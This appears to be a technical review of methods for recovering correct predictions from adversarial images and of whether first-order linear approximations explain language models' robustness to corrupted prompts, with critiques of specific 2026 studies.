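A defender can sometimes recover the right answer without changing the image. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) do this by using the fact that attacks tend to turn certain classes into certain others. They attack a set of images whose original predictions they know. For each class that the network predicts after the attack, they average the class probabilities it gave to the corresponding original images. When the network assigns a new adversarial example to that class, they guess the class with the highest average.

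On MNIST, this method recovered the network's original prediction for 40 percent of FGSM examples, compared with 11 percent for a random guess among the other nine digits. Li and colleagues also tested it on a ResNet-50 with Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A random guess there would be right 0.3 percent of the time, while the method recovered 18.7 percent of the original predictions after DeepFool and 16.3 percent after FGSM. When the attacker chose the target class at random, the rate fell to 0.3 percent because there was no pattern to learn.

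The pattern comes from the arrangement of the decision boundaries. DeepFool moves an image toward the nearest boundary, and in 66 percent of cases the adversarial class was the one the network had ranked second for the original image. Confident errors were again harder to reverse. When Li and colleagues required an FGSM attack on another network to reach a probability of at least 0.9 for the wrong class, the recovery rate fell from 15.8 to 8.3 percent. They suggest that this requirement led the attack to less predictable classes, so distance from the boundary may not be the only reason for the drop.

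Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use the same arrangement with a gradient. They attack the adversarial example again, lowering the network's confidence in the current class until the prediction changes, and take the new class as the answer. Because this would also change correct predictions, they apply it only to images that a separate detector has flagged.

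But the nearest boundary may lead to the wrong class. Suppose the right class scores 2 points below the current one and the gap closes by 10 points per unit of distance, while a third class scores 0.5 below and its gap closes by 5 points per unit. Under the linear approximation, the boundary with the right class is 0.2 away and the boundary with the third class is 0.1 away, so the second attack would probably reach the third class first. Morimoto and colleagues report consistent results across several attacks, but expect difficulty with examples far from the boundary and with targeted attacks that choose an initially unlikely class.

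### Corrections for CLIP

Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its embedding (the vector that represents it) with the embeddings of written class names. Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute, so correction at test time is attractive. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) changes the image so that its embedding moves away from where it started, on the assumption that an attack has put it in the wrong place. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends this approach by using several views of the image.

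Su and Balogh (2025) point out in *ATAC* that moving away from a wrong answer does not guarantee moving towards the right one. Their method corrects the image's embedding directly, without a gradient. It flips and rotates the image to make five altered copies, then computes the difference between the image's embedding and each copy's. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, which is typical of attacked images, the method shifts the embedding along their average.

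Under 10-step PGD at 4/255, average accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.9 percent with this method and 19.7 percent with the earlier counterattack. The 80.9 percent is higher than undefended CLIP's accuracy on clean images, which is 62.6 percent. On CIFAR-100, the corrected model classified 86 percent of attacked images correctly but only 53 percent of clean ones. An attack can make images easier to classify only if the perturbation carries information about the label. PGD uses the true label to choose the perturbation, and the correction seems to recover some of that information.

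Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in attacks of this kind. They report that it still outperforms other test-time defences when the attack lacks the flaw or takes the correction into account. However, the 80.9 percent figure does not measure robustness against such attacks. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) had already described a similar leak, using a correction network that received only the classifier's scores.

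*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) adds a protective wrapper to models that adapt during use. The wrapper held up against AutoAttack perturbations made on a different model, but here too the advantage was far smaller when the attacker targeted the wrapped model itself.

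## Does the linear approximation explain which corrupted prompts a language model still answers correctly?

Nobody has shown that it does. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that the linear approximation is less accurate for corrupted prompts that a language model gets wrong than for those it still gets right. But computing the approximation's error requires the clean prompt, and the larger errors could result from the model's failure rather than explain it.

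### Why the test moves to hidden states

Unlike an image, a prompt cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies one percent of the way from "hands" to "feet". We can still compute gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens. However, deleting a word shifts every later token, and a misspelling can split one token into several, so the clean and corrupted prompts no longer line up and there is no obvious δ to put into the formula.

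Researchers get around this by comparing the two prompts inside the model. A transformer keeps a vector called the hidden state at every token position, and each layer updates these vectors. The model chooses the next token from the last position's hidden state. Every prompt has a last position, so one can subtract one prompt's hidden state from the other's even if the prompts differ in length. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does this for two prompts with the same meaning. If h₀ and h₁ are their hidden states and y is a possible next token, then

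log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀)·(h₁ − h₀).

The approximation is accurate if h₀ and h₁ are close enough, but prompts with similar wording can have hidden states that are far apart. The formula also covers only the layers after the one that produced h₀ and h₁, so it does not describe how the earlier layers turned the corrupted text into h₁.

### How linear are transformers from one hidden state to another?

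The approximation can work well for small changes. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) tested it on small GPT-2-style models with prompts such as a list of capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is". They measured the score of "Madrid" minus the score of one chosen rival, "London". After layer 7, they added increasing multiples of a fixed vector to the hidden state at the last position. Over the range they plotted, the linearization error mostly stayed below 20 percent of the predicted change. The effect of adding two vectors was also close to the sum of their separate effects. At some other layers and positions, the response was strongly nonlinear.

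Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, asked whether a layer has roughly the same Jacobian for different prompts. If so, one linear map per layer would be enough to plan changes to the model's behaviour. They computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers but around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts about the same concept.

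These scores may overstate how linear the layers are, because they compare only the directions in which a layer's output changes most. If two Jacobians have the same single dominant output direction, their similarity is close to 1, even if the input changes that produce that output are perpendicular to each other. The scores also describe one layer at a time, but a corrupted prompt affects the answer through all the remaining layers, which can amplify any linearization error.

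Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, replaced a layer with linear maps fitted to nearby hidden states, then measured how much the model's output changed. Across all cases, larger errors in the maps went with larger changes in output, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.80 where the maps fitted well, but only 0.06 where they fitted worst. In those worst-fitted cases, the errors of small nonlinear networks still had a correlation of 0.53 with the change in output. Part of the linear maps' error is unrelated to nonlinearity, because the maps process each token separately and leave out information from the others.

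### Plateaus in the output

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of a transformer's hidden states where small changes hardly affect the output, surrounded by boundaries where small changes affect it strongly. These stable regions appear during training and become more distinct in larger models. They seem to be much larger than the linear regions of piecewise linear networks, and prompts with similar meanings tend to fall in the same stable region.

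On such a plateau, the gradient says almost nothing about how far away the edge is. Suppose the margin at distance s from the clean hidden state is

m(s) = 10/(1 + e^(5(s − 2))) − 5.

At s = 0 the margin is almost 5 and the slope is −0.0023, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is about 2,200, while the true distance is 2. A corruption that moves the hidden state by 1 leaves the answer unchanged and has a linearization error of about 0.06. One that moves it by 3 changes the answer and has an error of about 9.9. The linearization error therefore separates the two cases perfectly, although the linear approximation predicts no meaningful change in either. The underlying difference between the cases is how far the corruption moved the hidden state.

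Work on "attribution patching" documents related failures in real models. Activation patching copies a hidden state, or another internal value, from one run of a model into another run and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change with a gradient, which takes far less computation. *AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which the estimate misses important components:

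- Attention is saturated. A layer already gives nearly all its attention to one token, so the gradient is close to zero, although a larger change would redirect the attention.
- Positive and negative effects cancel, which leaves a small total that is easy to get wrong.

To address the first problem, the paper recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. For the second, it randomly drops parts of the gradient computation so that the effects no longer cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead flags unreliable estimates and adds a second-order correction to them. This correction would help little on a plateau, where the curvature is also close to zero. In the example above, it would increase the predicted fall at s = 3 from 0.007 to about 0.06.

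### Testing corrupted prompts

Garg and Beck studied recovery from corrupted prompts in two kinds of model. For the first kind, they trained two attention-only transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, from scratch on clean arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. At test time, they replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, but never the last one. The models often still predicted the right next number.

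The second kind consisted of five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They answered science questions from ARC-Challenge, everyday questions from CommonsenseQA, and factual questions about a short passage. Garg and Beck used up to 500 examples per task and corrupted 10 to 100 percent of the relevant text in four ways. For the examples in the table, they corrupted half of the text in a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands.

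| Corruption | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Deletes words | "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" |
| Replacement | Substitutes common function words | "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them." |
| Spelling | Shuffles the letters inside words | "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly" |
| Distractor | Inserts irrelevant sentences | "Dolphins jump water. Monkeys climb." |

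Dropout and replacement did the most damage, and distractors did the least. The multiple-choice options stayed intact, so some of the apparent recoveries must be lucky guesses. A model may also pick "dry palms" because it is the most plausible option, without reconstructing the question.

To measure the linearization error at a given layer, Garg and Beck followed four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt, record the hidden state at the last position, and compute the gradient of the expected token's score. In the pretrained models, this is the first token of the model's answer to the clean prompt.
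2. Run the corrupted prompt and subtract the clean hidden state from the corrupted one. The difference is the displacement e.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but add αe to the hidden state at the last position, where α is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. All other positions keep their clean values.
4. Compare the actual change in the score with the linear prediction, α∇g·e, where g is the score as a function of the hidden state.

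At a quarter of the displacement, the prediction was close to the actual change for both recovered and failed prompts. At the full displacement, the errors were much larger for the failed prompts. Both the pretrained and the attention-only models showed this pattern. Garg and Beck interpret it as a sign that, for failed prompts, there is more curvature along the path from the clean state to the corrupted one.

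### How large is the gap?

The paper gives three accounts of how much larger the errors were for failed prompts:

| Failed-to-recovered ratio | Step α | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 2, rising to about 4 | 0.25 to 1 | A plot of the pretrained models |
| About 8 | 1 | The same plot |
| 6 to 8 | 1 | The final layer |

The ratios of 4 and 8 cannot both describe the same average. The gap grew with depth, so 4 may be an average over layers and 8 the ratio near the output.

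In their conclusions, Garg and Beck attribute the ratio of 6 to 8 to the attention-only models. This is hard to reconcile with the models' described design, in which only a linear map follows the last layer, so the linearization error there should be zero for every prompt. Unless the models have another nonlinear step, the ratio more likely comes from the pretrained models, where the deepest layer tested was the second-to-last.

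Garg and Beck also fitted straight lines to the errors of four pretrained models:

| Model | Slope, recovered | Slope, failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.064 | 0.219 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.051 | 0.221 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.049 | 0.188 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.021 | 0.186 | 8.9 |

It isn't clear what these slopes measure. The table's caption relates the error to a "residual norm", which probably means the length of the displacement. The main text instead cites the table as evidence that errors grow faster with depth in failed cases. The lines for the two largest models explain at least 98 percent of the variation, so the points are probably averages rather than individual prompts.

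Even if the slopes are errors per unit of displacement, they don't separate curvature from distance. A second-order error grows with the square of the displacement, so the error per unit still grows with the displacement. For a fixed curvature of 0.1, a displacement of 2 gives an error of 0.2, or 0.1 per unit, and a displacement of 8 gives an error of 3.2, or 0.4 per unit.

### Could failed prompts simply be farther away?

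Garg and Beck considered whether corruption moves the hidden state farther in failed cases, or whether the model is already more sensitive in those cases. They reject both as full explanations because either would keep the ratio of failed to recovered errors constant at every step size α. The observed ratio doubled as α increased, and they argue that curvature predicts this growth because its effect scales with α².

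This argument doesn't work. If the errors come only from second-order curvature, they are

½α²|eᵀHe|

for both groups, where H is the Hessian at the clean hidden state. The factor α² cancels in the ratio, so pure curvature also predicts a constant. Sensitivity in the first-order sense has no effect on the errors at all, because step 4 subtracts the linear prediction. The growing ratio therefore points to effects beyond second order, such as an abrupt change at the edge of a plateau.

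Those higher-order effects don't rule out a larger displacement either. Suppose the linearization error at distance s from the clean state is s² + s⁴ for every prompt, so the model behaves identically in both groups. Let the corruption move recovered prompts by 1 and failed prompts by 1.5.

| Step α | Error, recovered | Error, failed | Ratio | Ratio with s² alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 2.25 |
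| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 2.8 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 2.87 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 7.31 | 3.7 | 2.25 |

The ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.7, close to the reported rise from 2 to 4, and the groups differ only in how far the corruption moved them.

Garg and Beck's measurements suggest that distance matters a great deal in the 10-layer attention-only model. The cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted hidden states stayed at about 0.95 in every layer for recovered sequences, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer for failed ones. The model rescales its hidden states after each layer, which should give them roughly equal lengths. The squared distance between the clean and corrupted states is then proportional to one minus the cosine, so in the last layer it is 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as large for failed sequences. With equal curvature, second-order errors would also be 12 times as large,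 which is more than any ratio in the paper.

The calculation doesn't extend to the pretrained models. After mild corruptions, and on the multiple-choice tasks more generally, their failed and recovered prompts often had similar cosines. A better test would compare failed and recovered prompts with the same displacement length at the same layer.

### Large errors as a result of failure

Near the output, a larger linearization error for failed prompts partly follows from how failure is defined. At the full step, the last position has the same hidden state as in the corrupted run. If only one layer remains, it can still read the clean hidden states at the other positions, but it can do little to restore the clean answer, so the patched run almost reproduces the corrupted run's output. In that output, the expected token's score has usually dropped a long way if the prompt failed and changed less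 if it recovered.

Garg and Beck compare absolute errors, which can be larger for failed prompts even when the linear approximation is equally good for both groups. Suppose the linear prediction is always wrong by 20 percent of the actual change. A recovered prompt whose score falls by 1 then has an error of 0.2, while a failed prompt whose score falls by 8 has an error of 1.6, which is 8 times as large. Dividing each error by the actual change would remove this effect.

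Measuring at an early layer avoids this problem but misses most of the corruption. In another experiment, they ran corrupted sequences through the 10-layer model and restored the clean hidden state at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the last position. The pretrained models showed a similar pattern. So in the early layers, the displacement at the last position contains little of the damage, which probably explains why failed and recovered prompts had almost the same linearization error in the first layer.

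The best place to run the test is in the middle layers, ideally by moving every position towards its corrupted state at once. Garg and Beck describe such an experiment for the attention-only models, but they give no linear prediction to compare it with.

### What a first-order prediction of failure would require

To predict failure, one would compute the margin m at the clean hidden state and its gradient, then check whether

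m(h) + ∇m(h)·e < 0.

Garg and Beck tracked the score of one token, which isn't enough to determine whether a model still answers a corrupted prompt correctly. If the scores of the expected token and every other token all fall by 3, the answer doesn't change.

The size of the linear approximation's error doesn't determine whether it correctly predicts failure. Suppose a prompt has a margin of 2, which falls by 8 when the approximation predicts a fall of 3. The error is 5, but the approximation correctly predicts failure because the predicted margin is below zero. If the margin instead falls by 6 and the predicted fall is 1, the error is again 5, but the approximation misses the failure. Large errors among failed prompts can therefore occur whether or not the approximation predicted those failures.

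*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tested a linear approximation under small random changes to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, rather than to its prompts. It compared the model's next-token choices with those predicted by linearized scores. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the approximation reproduced 89.7 percent of the choices that changed. Agreement was lower for larger perturbations. The 89.7 percent figure doesn't include false alarms, where the approximation predicts a change that doesn't happen, but it shows that predicting changed answers with a first-order approximation is feasible.

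The AUC is the usual summary of how well a measure separates failures from recoveries. It is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen recovery, so random guessing gives 0.5. Garg and Beck define a score based on the linearization error at the full step but don't report its AUC. For cosine similarity in the attention-only models, they report AUCs between 0.80 and 0.95 among sequences with the same amount of corruption. Both measures require the clean prompt, and anyone who has it could give it to the model instead of the corrupted one.

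### A probe that needs only the corrupted prompt

Garg and Beck also trained a linear probe to predict failure from the corrupted prompt's hidden state after the first layer. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and it doesn't use the gradient or a linear approximation of the model. Its average AUC was 0.78. Flagging the 10 percent of prompts with the highest predicted risk caught 16 to 33 percent of all failures, and 58 to 77 percent of the flagged prompts failed.

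The probe could help decide which prompts to check, but it is weak evidence about recovery. Its AUC of 0.78 pools all the corruption rates, so it may partly detect how badly a prompt is damaged. Garg and Beck warn about this problem when they evaluate cosine similarity at fixed rates. On ARC, a similar probe could tell corrupted from clean prompts after the first layer with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, so the damage is easy to detect there. The failure label also depends only on the answer to the corrupted prompt. If the data include questions that the model gets wrong even when they are clean, the probe can gain accuracy by recognizing difficult questions.

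### Finetuning on corrupted sequences

Finetuning on corrupted inputs made the 10-layer model far more tolerant of corruption. Garg and Beck replaced some of the numbers in its training sequences with zeros and trained it to predict the original numbers. Before this finetuning, accuracy fell to 50 percent when 40 percent of the numbers were corrupted. After finetuning with half of the numbers corrupted, accuracy did not fall to 50 percent until 90 percent were corrupted. Accuracy on clean sequences dropped only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. Finetuning with 90 percent corruption was less effective and lowered clean accuracy to 60 percent.

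This tolerance is possible because arithmetic sequences are highly redundant. The step between numbers is constant, so two surviving numbers at known positions are enough to work out the rest. When 90 percent of a 40-number sequence is corrupted, four numbers are still intact.

The finetuned models also had smaller linearization errors relative to displacement, with the largest reduction at about 50 percent corruption. Garg and Beck present this as an association between robustness and a more linear response. They did not train a model for linearity alone, so the finetuned model may have learned to ignore the corrupted numbers, which would make its hidden states move less. Smaller movement could itself lower the relative error, because a second-order error divided by the displacement still shrinks as the displacement does.

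Finetuning Llama-3-8B on corrupted text generally improved robustness, most clearly on factual questions. No single corruption rate was best for every task. The paper links the gains to lower linearization error only in the attention-only model.

### Which layer is responsible for a failure?

The layer with the largest linearization error need not be where the failure began. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared three ways to identify the responsible layer when typos, scanning errors or similar damage cause a wrong answer:

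- **Sensitivity:** how much the corruption changes the direction of the average hidden state.
- **Causal role:** how often restoring the clean hidden state at that layer restores the right answer.
- **Repairability:** how much a small trained add-on, called an adapter, improves accuracy on corrupted prompts.

The three measures peaked at different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models where patching was reliable enough for the main comparison, the rank correlations between sensitivity and causal role ranged from −0.72 to −0.88. These figures are less precise than they look because neighbouring layers give similar values. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

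In Phi-3.5, restoring the hidden state worked best in layers 1 to 8, but failed and successful prompts differed most in layers 28 to 32. A large difference near the output can therefore result from damage in earlier layers. The errors Garg and Beck measured also separated the two groups most clearly in late layers, which makes them harder to interpret.

The amount of change in the hidden states also predicted failure poorly. Within a model, divergence in the final layer predicted failure only weakly, and between models, the one with more divergence could even fail less often. On three types of typing error, Llama-3-8B's final-layer divergence was about four times that of Phi-3.5, yet Llama-3-8B kept 87 to 90 percent of its correct answers and Phi-3.5 kept only 60 to 72 percent.

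*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of restoration on answers that flip when a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. It treats a high recovery rate as evidence that the failure is localized. Even when the failure is localized, a learned correction may work poorly at that location. Restoring a clean hidden state uses information that a deployed model doesn't have, much as a gradient step towards the right class needs the label. An adapter must learn one change to apply to every prompt, including clean ones.

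Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters on different groups of layers and tested them on corrupted mathematics problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three models with usable results.

| Model | Worst group of layers | Deepest group | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

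Adapters in the earliest layers, where restoration worked well, also lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to an early adapter changing the hidden states of clean prompts in every layer after it. Deeper adapters caused less total change. The losses were much smaller on multiple-choice questions, possibly because the model generated only a short answer and errors had less time to accumulate.
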